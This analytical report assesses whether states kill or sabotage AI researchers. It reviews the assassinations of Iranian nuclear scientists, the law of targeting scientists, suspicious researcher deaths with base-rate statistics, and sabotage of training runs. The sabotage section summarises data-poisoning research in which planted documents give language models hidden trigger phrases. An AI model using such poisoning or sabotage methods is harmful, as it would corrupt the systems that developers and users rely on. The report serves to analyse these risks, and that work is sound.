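In 1962 Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, reportedly killed a German businessman who bought parts for Egypt's missile programme. In 1980 someone beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel room, and the police never identified the killer. According to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024), Israel was then targeting Iraqi nuclear scientists and trying to sabotage their facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq then secretly pursued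 a bomb until the 1991 Gulf War.

### What Jordan and Whitlark counted

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 instances of what they call "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they define this as a state capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. Frazier gives the figure as more than 100 nuclear scientists, which is slightly too high and easy to mistake for a death toll. Whitlark put the number of killings at 48 in a 2022 talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center.

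Jordan and Whitlark found that at least four countries had targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. In some of the earliest cases, the Allies and the Soviet Union captured German scientists both to deny others their expertise and to use it in their own programmes.

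Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it. They think it could even strengthen a country's desire for nuclear weapons, since dead scientists become martyrs and the public rallies behind the government.

This conclusion is plausible, but their article doesn't estimate the delay in any particular case. Jordan's CV on the Georgia Tech website lists their fuller study, *Targeting the Talent*, as work in progress. The effect is also hard to isolate, because a state that kills scientists has usually tried sanctions, sabotage or bombing as well. Whitlark said in her talk that 48 killings is a lot only if the strategy doesn't work.

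### Iran from 2007 to 2020

Iran offers the best test, because its scientists have come under attack for almost 20 years. Most lists of the dead begin with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning, though his death may have been an accident. In 2010 bombs killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi and the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari, and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in 2011. *Three national newspapers spotlight killings of Iranian nuclear scientists*, in Physics Today, recounts the rush-hour attack that killed a scientist named Roshan in early 2012. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence regarded as the architect of Iran's weapons programme.

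That makes six deaths, though Jordan and Whitlark count ten before June 2025, presumably because they include people others leave out. Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the early killings, and all three denied it. Most outside experts now attribute the campaign to Israel.

These killings did not stop Iran from expanding its nuclear programme. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, argued that Iran "would have had a bomb a long time ago" without the repeated setbacks to its programme. But his argument holds only if Iran was trying to build a bomb throughout. US intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, believe that Iran halted its warhead work in 2003. If it did, the lack of a bomb in 2025 is poor evidence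 that the killings worked.

Perkovich (2020) argues in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* that the people who killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020 mostly wanted to make trouble between Tehran and the incoming American administration. Delaying the programme may not have been their main purpose. A killing can therefore succeed politically without slowing the programme. The European Union called Fakhrizadeh's killing "a criminal act", according to The Iran Primer.

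### The killings of June 2025

Israel began targeting Iran's nuclear scientists openly on 13 June 2025, when it started a 12-day war by bombing the scientists' homes, nuclear sites and military leaders. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Israeli analysts had listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists and cut the list to about a dozen. Israel says it killed 11 senior scientists.

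Ambassador Zarka gave the Associated Press a higher figure of at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers (carried by Arab News as *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack on Iran's nuclear know-how*, 2025). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, identified 19 in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, but could link only the 11 on Israel's list to weapons work. The other eight included the wife of one of the 11 and an AI expert who may have been killed by an explosion in a neighbouring building.

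The strikes also killed many people with no part in the programme. Mekhennet and colleagues, with the investigative group Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. One strike, on an apartment block for professors, killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, the first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian. He ran SPND, the defence research organisation that Fakhrizadeh had founded and that Western governments accuse of preparing for a bomb. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) quotes an Israeli security source who listed as targets both scientists and "the ranks that could replace them". There would be no need to target the replacements if killing the leaders had removed the knowledge.

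### How much time the killings bought

Israeli officials claimed almost immediately that the killings had delayed Iran's programme by years. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar said that killing scientists and military commanders had set Iran back by two to three years (Aziz, 2025, *Iran Confirms 14th Nuclear Scientist Killed in Israeli Strike*). Zarka put the delay at "quite a number of years".

Outside analysts were more doubtful. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that the blueprints would still be around and that less qualified substitutes would "get the job done eventually". Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst in Geneva, thought the supply of enriched uranium mattered most, because the rest of the work is fairly well known.

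American intelligence estimates are closer to their view. Reuters reported in May 2026, in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, published by The Straits Times, that before June 2025 US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, about six months longer. That difference reflects the bombing of three enrichment plants as well as the deaths, so on these estimates the deaths alone delayed a bomb by less than six months. The estimate did not change after the 2026 war, although Israel had killed more scientists by then.

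The best argument for a larger effect is the scientists' experience. The 11 on Israel's list were 60 years old on average, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that in such a secretive programme only a few people may have known how all the parts of a weapon fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive. The institute's head, David Albright, accepted that nobody can bomb knowledge, but insisted that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

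This damage might not show up in an estimate of how soon Iran could build a crude bomb. An Iranian official boasted that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five, admitted that the gap would take time to fill. His admission is more credible because he had reason to play down the loss.

The evidence since then also points to delay. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme, told CNN in spring 2026 that Iran could build a simple bomb within one to two years if the war stopped. In July Ynet reported that former senior intelligence and security officials thought Iran still had the expertise to rebuild (*There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear*, 2026). In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai said that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly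 but that Iran could recover (Cohen, *The threat from Isfahan*, 2026).

The killings and bombing together probably delayed Iran by months in building a crude bomb, and perhaps by years in building a reliable missile warhead. Nobody outside Iran can check this, because the IAEA has had no access to the key sites since June 2025. Tobey warned in 2012 that killing scientists would give a country a reason to cooperate less with inspectors, though Iran could also cite the bombing as a reason.

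### Would it work on an AI programme?

The case for killing scientists assumes that:

- few people hold the critical knowledge;
- much of that knowledge is tacit, so documents can't replace the people;
- replacements take years to train;
- fear keeps others from joining or staying.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* reports that Israeli intelligence concluded that possibly fewer than 40 people in Iran knew how to turn enriched uranium into a working weapon. If an attacker killed ten of 40 at random, there would be a 25% chance of losing know-how that only one person had. The chance would fall to about 1.2% if three people had it, and to about 0.04% if five did. An attacker who knows exactly what each person knows can do much better than chance, but Tobey points out that this requires intimate knowledge of a secret programme's daily work. The attacker also has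 to predict whose skills the programme will need next.

AI teams are larger. DeepSeek, for example, has credited roughly 200 researchers. Leading laboratories also compete within the same country and are often only a few months apart. If the best American laboratory lost all its researchers, the United States would still have the second-best laboratory, so it would fall back by roughly the gap between the two.

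Frazier argues that a few AI experts are nonetheless exceptionally valuable, and cites reported signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show what a researcher is worth to a company competing with domestic rivals, but are much weaker evidence of how far the country would fall behind without that researcher. A company might gain billions by releasing a product three months before its competitor, even if the country would otherwise have had an equally good product three months later.

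Tacit knowledge matters in both nuclear weapons design and AI. Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* discusses a 1995 argument by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if designers stopped passing on their know-how. But that would take a break in design work long enough to lose a whole generation of designers, and Iran has not had such a break. AI know-how spreads constantly as people publish, change employers and copy one another's methods. Code, experiment records and finished models also remain after the people who made them are gone, and a laboratory can keep using a model even if none of its remaining staff could have built it.

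Replacements should also be quicker to train in AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so nobody has decades of experience with it. AI models also do a growing part of the research. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model that helps with experiments, and an attacker can't reduce their number by killing people. Human researchers still choose the directions and judge the results, so losing the best of them would slow the work, but the effect should shrink as the models improve.

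Fear could have more effect on AI researchers than on Iran's weapons scientists. During the 2025 war Israel publicly threatened scientists who might take up nuclear weapons work. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, says in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* that the dead scientists' successors may be less motivated. AI researchers at private companies can resign more easily than scientists in a military programme, and many could find well-paid work in a safer field. Frazier imagines that after an attack some would leave the field or take their expertise to a country that protects them better.

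But an attacker can't easily frighten researchers and still deny responsibility, because a death that looks like an accident frightens nobody and an obviously deliberate killing invites retaliation. Open attacks could also rally researchers behind their government and persuade the government to take over the work. Iran did not give up its programme when its scientists were killed. According to Padovan, it moved its surviving scientists to secure villas and replaced those who taught at universities.

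The case for killing scientists is strongest when the race is very short. If a government believed that a rival was weeks away from superintelligence, even a two-month delay could seem decisive. Tobey observes that when a state fears annihilation, doing something will nearly always look better than doing nothing. Tight security could make the rival more vulnerable at that point, because restricting a breakthrough to a dozen people to prevent theft also makes those people harder to replace. To protect itself against both theft and the sudden loss of staff, a laboratory has to share its most important methods with enough people to continue the work, and keep good records.

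Even then, the attacker would need to know that the breakthrough was close, that a few people were essential, and that the work could not be completed from their notes or by their models. The Allies got these things wrong about Heisenberg. Killing would also make the rival more secretive, so the attacker would know even less afterwards. China and the United States could also retaliate against each other far more severely than Iran could against Israel. Killing AI researchers would therefore probably gain a state very little time, at very high risk.

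### What the law allows

A state that kills a foreign scientist in peacetime violates the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, unless it can plead self-defence. In the United States, Executive Order 12333 also forbids government employees to engage in assassination, but it doesn't define the word.

The U.S. Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), by the Army lawyer Hays Parks, examines the order's ban on assassination. Parks described assassination as, in general, murdering a chosen individual for political purposes, and concluded that international law would prohibit it in peacetime even without the order. He made an exception for self-defence against an actual or imminent attack or a continuing threat. His peacetime examples were mostly pirates, bandits, guerrillas and terrorists. Tobey argues that nuclear scientists are different because they pose no immediate threat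 of violence.

Parks came to a very different conclusion about war. He thought civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons programme could be legitimate targets, and gave the Manhattan Project as an example, since more than 90% of its staff were civilians. Attacking such people, he wrote, "would not constitute assassination". His memorandum clearly contradicts Frazier, who reports that Parks found the opposite. Parks stated that the memorandum was legal analysis, not official policy.

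In an armed conflict, the rule of distinction requires each side to distinguish between civilians and combatants and forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that scientists who are members of the armed forces do not have this protection, whatever their duties, citing the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Frazier extends this exception to scientists "working for or with the armed forces", which would include a contractor's staff, whom Schmitt considers civilians.

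Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance with three conditions, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation:

- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly.
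- Its purpose is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

Most of the disagreement is about direct causation. The Red Cross requires the harm to follow in a single causal step, so it excludes research and weapons design unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation. The experts it consulted agreed that an enemy may not attack munitions workers on their way to work, but some doubted that this protection could hold in extreme cases, such as nuclear experts in the Second World War whose knowledge might have decided the outcome.

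Schmitt, who took part in those meetings, would instead ask how essential a person's work is to the use of force. He leaned towards thinking the Israeli attacks of June 2025 were lawful, but stressed that he did not have enough facts. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* describes an overwhelming consensus among academic experts that scientists do not participate directly in hostilities. The Red Cross reading protects civilians better, because most weapons research could count as essential to a war under a looser test.

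### An engineer whose company sells to a military

Suppose an engineer works for an AI company that sells the same model to the public and to the army. In peacetime a foreign state may not kill her, even though her company supplies the army. If the two countries go to war, whether it may kill her depends on what she does.

| Her work in wartime | Red Cross guidance | Schmitt's approach | Parks's memorandum |
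|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the general model | Protected | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Designs a new AI weapon in the company's office | Protected | Depends on how vital and how advanced the work is | A possible target if she holds a key post in a vital programme |
| Adjusts a targeting system for a planned strike | A target while she does so | A target | A target |

Her work on the general model fails at least the third condition because, like most AI researchers, she isn't doing it to harm an enemy. Schmitt writes that research which merely turns out to be useful for a weapon does not make a scientist a target, even if it contributes to the weapon.

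Her workplace may have less legal protection from attack than she does. If the army's systems run in the company's data centre, the building could be a military objective, and Parks considered civilians inside such a place to be at risk for as long as they are there. The attacker would still have to take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage.

A government that expected superintelligence to decide the war might argue that the legal doubts about nuclear experts also apply to its rival's AI researchers. It would have to show that a particular engineer's knowledge was exceptional and potentially decisive, which is hard for someone on a team of several hundred. The rival could also use the same legal argument to justify killing that government's researchers.

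## Have AI researchers been killed by rival states?

No public evidence shows that a state has killed anyone because of their work on AI, but several deaths in Iran, Russia, France, China and the United States have led to accusations or rumours of such a killing. A death counts as one only if a state caused it, meant to kill that particular person, and did so because of the person's AI work.

### Two wartime deaths

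Majid Tajan-Jari, who taught AI in Tehran, died in June 2025 during Israel's 12-day war with Iran. A tribute on Instagram by maedetech (2025), archived by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, calls him a founding figure of the education group AIolearn and says he died after a missile attack on a civilian area. According to a comment on the post, the missile hit the building opposite his, and the blast destroyed his own building. He died of internal bleeding after several operations.

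An Instagram comment is weak evidence, but it fits what else is known. Tajan-Jari appears to be the AI expert whom the Institute for Science and International Security counted among the dead but could not link to weapons work. Israel was publicly naming the scientists it had killed, so it had little reason to omit one it had targeted. His colleagues could easily have presented him as a target but didn't. Israel probably killed him by accident while attacking someone or something else.

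Mikhail Shatsky's death was almost certainly deliberate, if the reports are right. In December 2024 Ukrainian media reported that a gunman had shot him near Moscow, and unnamed Ukrainian sources attributed the killing to Ukraine's military intelligence service. The reports described Shatsky as head of software at Mars, a Russian design bureau, where he helped modernise cruise missiles that Russia was firing at Ukraine. Some said he was also working on AI for drones.

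The claim that Ukraine killed him gets grade 4 because the sources offered no proof. It is more believable than most grade 4 claims because the sources were taking credit rather than blaming an enemy, though an intelligence service also gains from looking capable. He designed missiles that were hitting Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an obvious and sufficient motive to kill him whether or not he also worked on AI.

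### The killing of Ali Ehsanian in Nice

Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian researcher in AI and wireless networks, died in Nice on 28 March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel again attacked Iran. In June an Iranian state channel suggested that Israel's Mossad had killed him. Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) says the death "fits neatly" into a decades-long Israeli campaign against Iranian science.

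Bar (2026), in *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad*, summarises the case Press TV made. Ehsanian had a doctorate from the Sorbonne and had worked with Iran's defence ministry during his military service between 2018 and 2020. His field has uses in drone swarms and electronic warfare, and Israel has killed Iranian scientists before. These facts are also consistent with his having died for some other reason. Military service is compulsory for Iranian men, so a defence project six years earlier is weak evidence of his importance.

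The French investigation points to a different suspect. The day after the killing, the Nice prosecutor announced that a 33-year-old man had died after being wounded in the throat, apparently with a blade, in the shared area of his apartment building. Police had detained a 15-year-old boy with a record of violence and behavioural disorders, according to AFP's *Nice : un adolescent en garde à vue après un meurtre* (2026). The date, place and injury match those of this killing, but the prosecutor did not name the victim, which probably explains why Bar, writing in June, thought French prosecutors had identified no suspect.

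i24NEWS's *Chercheur iranien assassiné à Nice*, which does name Ehsanian, reported almost three months after the killing that the boy was in custody and under formal investigation for *assassinat*, the French term for premeditated murder. Investigators were still trying to establish a motive, and nothing they had made public pointed to a foreign operation. That appears to be the latest public account of the inquiry. The boy has not stood trial and is presumed innocent.

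In May, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry mentioned Ehsanian's death alongside the killings of two other Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism and terrorism, but he did not make the same accusation as Press TV. A racist attacker would not have cared what Ehsanian researched. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) quotes Press TV's phrase "long-term strategy of scientific decapitation", but a past strategy can't show who committed this murder. The accusation gets grade 4, and the reasoning behind it is no better than grade 5.

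A state could hire a teenager to kill someone, so the boy's arrest doesn't completely rule out a foreign operation. Payments or messages from a handler would be strong evidence of one, and French investigators are well placed to look for them.

### Feng Yanghe and the Chinese list

Feng Yanghe is the best-known AI expert on a list of at least nine Chinese scientists whose deaths some people find suspicious. He taught at China's National University of Defence Technology and led teams that built War Skull I and II, AI systems that the Chinese military uses to simulate battles. He died in Beijing in July 2023, aged 38.

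IBTimes UK's *China Scientist Deaths Resurface After Multiple US Cases* says Feng died in a late-night car crash, and cites a Newsweek article that described it as odd for officials to say he had been "sacrificed". Chinese officials commonly use that word for soldiers and police who die on duty, including in accidents, so it is less strange than it looks. According to his obituary, Feng was on his way to a "major mission".

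The other deaths the article describes are those of a satellite expert in a car accident, a drone pioneer, and two hypersonic flight specialists who had medical emergencies. The nine ranged in age from 26 to 68. The article mentions military analysts who discuss a "silent scientist war", but it notes that nobody has presented evidence linking the deaths to any government, and it quotes no Chinese official accusing a foreign state. Beijing protested publicly when the researcher Wang Danhao died after US officials questioned him, so it isn't always silent about such matters, but admitting that a rival had killed scientists on Chinese soil would be far more embarrassing.

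Feng also appears on a different list, in South China Morning Post's *Early deaths of top Chinese AI scientists raise concerns about industry pressures*, with four people who worked on image recognition or medical AI. Three of them died of illness and one of altitude sickness, at ages from 39 to 55. The article treats the deaths as a possible sign of stress and overwork. Feng's death therefore supports a theory about assassination when he is listed with weapons researchers, and one about working conditions when he is listed with people from the AI industry.

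The evidence for overwork is better, though not for Feng in particular. Times Higher Education's *'Worrying pattern' of early deaths among Chinese scientists* (2025) cites a database that lists at least 76 deaths of researchers under 60 in 2025 up to late November, compared with 44 in all of 2024. One of the dead, a 47-year-old at Zhejiang University who had a brain haemorrhage, had logged 319 working days between March 2024 and January 2025, against a legal limit of 183 for that period.

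The database includes only publicly reported deaths, and it must miss most deaths, because 76 is very few for a country with millions of researchers. The rise from 44 to 76 therefore doesn't prove that researchers are dying more often, since it could also reflect more attention to their deaths. The database does show how easily someone could pick nine names from a much larger number of early deaths.

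### The American list

In April 2026 the FBI and Congress took up a list of dead and missing Americans that had circulated in tabloids and on social media. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the FBI asking for a briefing about "at least ten individuals" with links to nuclear secrets or rocket technology. The committee acknowledged that it was relying on "unconfirmed public reporting", and most of the letter's footnotes cite the Daily Mail and the New York Post.

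Tuquero (2026) traced 14 names for PolitiFact in *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*. The table sorts them by what is known, including later findings.

| What is known | People | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide, suspect identified | 2 | A fusion scientist and an astrophysicist |
| Reported suicide or overdose | 2 | An anti-gravity researcher and a man linked to the Air Force |
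| Disappeared, then found dead | 3 | One in a lake, one in a burned car, one in a forest |
| Dead, cause not public | 3 | Two had worked for NASA, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville |
| Still missing at last report | 4 | A rocket-materials expert, a retired general, a construction foreman and a property custodian |

None of the 14 is known to have worked on AI. Their fields included comets, dark matter and chemical biology, and several were not scientists. So even if a foreign state had killed everyone on the list, that would not show that states kill AI researchers.

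The two homicides have fairly ordinary explanations so far. The man who shot the fusion scientist, Nuno Loureiro of MIT, had attended school with him in Portugal and also killed two students at Brown University. The Justice Department found that he had planned the Brown attack for years, but gave no motive. Police arrested a suspect in the shooting of the astrophysicist, Carl Grillmair, and believed the suspect and Grillmair did not know each other.

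The death of Melissa Casias, an administrative assistant at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, is the least settled. She disappeared in June 2025, and a hiker found her body near a handgun almost a year later. Los Angeles Times' *Inconclusive autopsy adds to mystery of Los Alamos lab worker found dead* (2026) reports that she died of a gunshot wound to the head. Her body was too decomposed for the examiner to determine whether she had fired the shot herself. State police had said in April that they did not suspect foul play, but her family does not believe she killed herself.

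Casias was one of four people on the list who disappeared in New Mexico within about ten months. This is the most striking cluster, but so many people in New Mexico work in the nuclear industry that anyone looking for missing people with nuclear connections would expect to find some there. Two of the other three reportedly left home with a handgun, which doesn't suggest that someone abducted them from the house. The retired general's wife pointed out that he had left the Air Force almost 13 years earlier and that any secrets he knew were very old.

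Officials have found no link between the cases. IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link* reports that both the FBI and NASA said they had seen no evidence of organised targeting. In an interview on 28 April, FBI director Kash Patel doubted that all the cases were connected and promised a final report "in short order", according to Fox News' *Kash Patel details White House Correspondents' Association Dinner shooting investigation*. The FBI does not appear to have published that report. Its deadline for briefing Congress also passed without a public account of what it had told the committee, according to IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Deadline Passes With No FBI Answers*. In August the Los Angeles Times still described the investigation as open.

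James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, thought a coincidence "very unlikely". In a CNN report carried by KION, the Democratic member James Walkinshaw replied that the United States has thousands of nuclear experts, so an adversary could not do much damage by targeting ten people. If he is right, an adversary would have little motive for such a campaign, but could still have run a badly planned one. Judging whether coincidence is unlikely requires knowing how many deaths to expect without any campaign.

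### How many deaths to expect

Shields's *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* argues that the number of cases is not unusual for the populations they come from, and that the conspiracy theory ignores base rates, meaning how often people in those populations die or go missing anyway.

A rough calculation supports this. It uses a pool of 50,000 people over four years, or 200,000 person-years. That pool is smaller than the combined workforce of the American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, and it leaves out NASA, the Air Force and the universities. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the United States has recently had roughly six homicides and 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year. Employed scientists and engineers are safer than average, so the calculation uses a quarter of the homicide rate and half the suicide rate. For deaths from all causes, it assumes 200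 per 100,000 a year, about half the national rate for people of working age.

| | Assumed rate per 100,000 a year | Expected in four years | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 200 | 400 | 10 |
| Homicides | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Suicides | 7 | 14 | 1 reported |

Ten deaths would be normal for a pool of only 1,250 people. The real pool is far larger, since the list includes a Novartis chemist and a researcher who had founded her own institute. The number of homicides also isn't surprising. Even if only 1.2 were expected, there would be about a one in three chance of two or more.

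The same reasoning applies to the Chinese list. At a death rate of one in 1,000 a year, which is lower than normal for working-age adults, nine deaths would be expected among 3,000 people in three years. China has far more than 3,000 defence researchers.

This test is of little use for the four people who are still missing, because official counts of missing persons mix long disappearances with people who come home within days. It also can't detect a small number of killings. When 400 deaths are expected, the actual total will often be 20 higher or lower by chance, so five assassinations would not stand out. The calculation shows that the list could be this long without a campaign of killings, but only an investigation of each death can show whether it was an assassination.

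### Choosing the pattern after the deaths

A fair test would define the group, the period and the kind of death before anyone counted cases. The people who compiled the American list instead began with deaths that looked strange, then looked for something the victims had in common. When a new case did not fit, they could widen the description from nuclear scientists to people linked to space, defence or secret research.

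This freedom makes a false pattern very likely. Suppose someone can choose among 20 separate combinations of field and period, each with a 5% chance of producing a suspicious-looking cluster by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With a few hundred combinations, a cluster is practically certain.

Publicity then adds more names, because reporters looking for dead scientists went back to older cases, such as an Army biochemist who died in 2022 after a vehicle hit him. Lubin, in *12 científicos en EE. UU. han muerto o desaparecido*, counts a UFO researcher who died on 20 April 2026, the day the House committee sent its letter. Lubin also reports that police had ruled out the involvement of other people in several cases and that relatives rejected the conspiracy theories. One man's daughter told CNN that her father had known medical problems. Lists of the cases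 tend to leave out such details.

Official attention can also make weak evidence look stronger. The tabloids reported a pattern, Congress cited the tabloids, and later articles could cite the investigations by Congress and the FBI. Fortune (2026) quotes Patel saying that the bureau would look for connections to classified information or foreign actors. That was reasonable to check, but opening an inquiry added no evidence that such connections existed.

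### Evidence that would change the verdict

States plot killings abroad, and American prosecutors can describe the plots in detail when they have the evidence. In September 2026 they charged five people over an alleged Russian plan to kill people in the United States and Europe. Boston 25 News' *Indictment says FBI shut down Russian plot to kill US individuals* reports that a recruit in the United States photographed places linked to a Russian dissident, then turned down $40,000 to have the dissident killed. The indictment gets grade 2, but the alleged targets were dissidents and supporters of Ukraine, not AI researchers.

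Comparable evidence about an AI researcher would change the verdict, such as payments to a killer, surveillance of the victim, or a suspect's contacts with an intelligence service. Leaked documents or a credible admission by the state responsible would also change it. The evidence would also have to show why the state chose that person. For example, a state might target an Iranian who designs military drones because of the drones, even if the drones use AI.

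Statistics could help show that a state had killed researchers if someone first counted the staff of particular laboratories and later found far more violent deaths among them than expected, especially among people working on the same project. A longer list of dead researchers would not be enough, because if 100,000 people worldwide do AI research and one in 1,000 dies each year, about 100 will die every year without any state being involved.

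## Sabotage of AI development, from corrupted training to bombed data centres

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI programme can attack the work instead of the people doing it. Sabotage ranges from planted faults that look like ordinary bugs to missile strikes on data centres. Secret sabotage can continue longer before the victim notices, while open attacks can destroy more but are much more likely to bring retaliation.

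| Form of sabotage | What it could achieve | When the victim would notice | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corruption of data or training | A weaker or less trustworthy model, wasted compute | After days or months, or never | Days to months |
| Tampering by an insider | The same, plus distrust among staff | After days or months | Days to months, plus the search for the culprit |
| Open cyberattack on supporting systems | Interrupted service or training, perhaps lost data | Within minutes or hours | Hours to weeks |
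| Physical attack | Destroyed buildings, chips and data | At once | Months to years without spare capacity |

The times in the first two rows are informed guesses, because only open attacks have much of a public record.

### What a hidden fault could cost

Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can return to the last good one after sabotage. The delay therefore depends mostly on how long the damage stays hidden. If a saboteur corrupts a training run on day 20, a developer that notices on day 21 loses one day of work, while one that notices on day 80 loses 60 days, plus the time it needs to find the fault.

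Sabotage can easily pass for an ordinary failure in a large training run, because these runs fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Meta still kept the training going more than 90% of the time, so a saboteur who only causes crashes would gain little.

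A fault would cause a long delay only if it made the model worse without stopping the run. Developers also check for this, by testing the model as it trains and comparing the results with predictions based on smaller models. They would probably notice a large drop in quality within days. A small one might go unnoticed until the end of training, but it would also do less harm.

Corrupted data can also teach a model to misbehave in particular situations. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number of documents required hardly rose with model size, up to 13 billion parameters. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation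 made models more likely to give harmful answers, although they still matched clean models on standard tests.

A flaw like this doesn't slow a rival down while it stays hidden. It would matter if the rival's army relied on the model in a war, or if the rival found the flaw and had to recheck everything it had built with the model. Text planted on the public internet to corrupt a rival's models could also corrupt the saboteur's own.

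### Stuxnet and the dispute over its effect

The best-studied case of covert sabotage against a state's technical programme is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. A security firm in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, more than a year after it began circulating. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility.

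In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz out of service. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Stuxnet had probably broken them. Iran replaced them within months.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), noted that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period of the attack. She argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

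Output might have risen faster without Stuxnet, so the rise doesn't prove that the attack failed. But losing 11% of the machines for a few months can't explain a two-year delay, so the American estimate makes sense only if Stuxnet also made Iran more cautious about expanding the plant. There is some evidence that it did, since Sanger reported that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. A delay of several months seems more likely than one of two years, but nobody outside Iran has the records to settle the question.

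An AI laboratory would probably recover faster from a comparable attack, because restoring files is easier than replacing centrifuges. But it would still lose trust in its own work. After finding one planted fault, it couldn't be sure that it had found them all, and might repeat months of sound experiments.

### The intern at ByteDance

An insider can sabotage training without a state's resources. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with a research project's model training. Online posts claimed that the damage had involved thousands of chips and cost more than $10 million. ByteDance called such figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern reportedly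 denied responsibility.

ByteDance's account rates roughly grade 3 as evidence that sabotage took place. The company had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing security failure, but it had reason to play down the cost. Nobody has produced evidence that a state was involved, and the motive was reportedly a grievance over how the team shared its computing resources.

The case shows that limiting who can read secret files doesn't prevent tampering. An intern needs permission to run and change code to do useful work, and the same permission makes tampering possible. A laboratory can record who makes each change and require a second person to approve it, but this slows research. If a disgruntled intern can disrupt a project alone, an insider advised by a foreign intelligence service could presumably do so more quietly.

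### Whether a state has sabotaged a frontier training run

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have sabotaged the training of a frontier model. The lack of public cases is by itself only weak evidence that no state has tried, since hidden sabotage rarely becomes public.

The speed of AI progress is better evidence. American and Chinese models have both improved quickly, and the gap between them has remained a matter of months. That record makes a long and successful sabotage campaign against either side unlikely, but it doesn't rule out small or failed attempts.

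All laboratories have disappointing training runs, and a suspicious government could blame any of them on sabotage by a rival. It might then retaliate even if no state had ever attempted such sabotage.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

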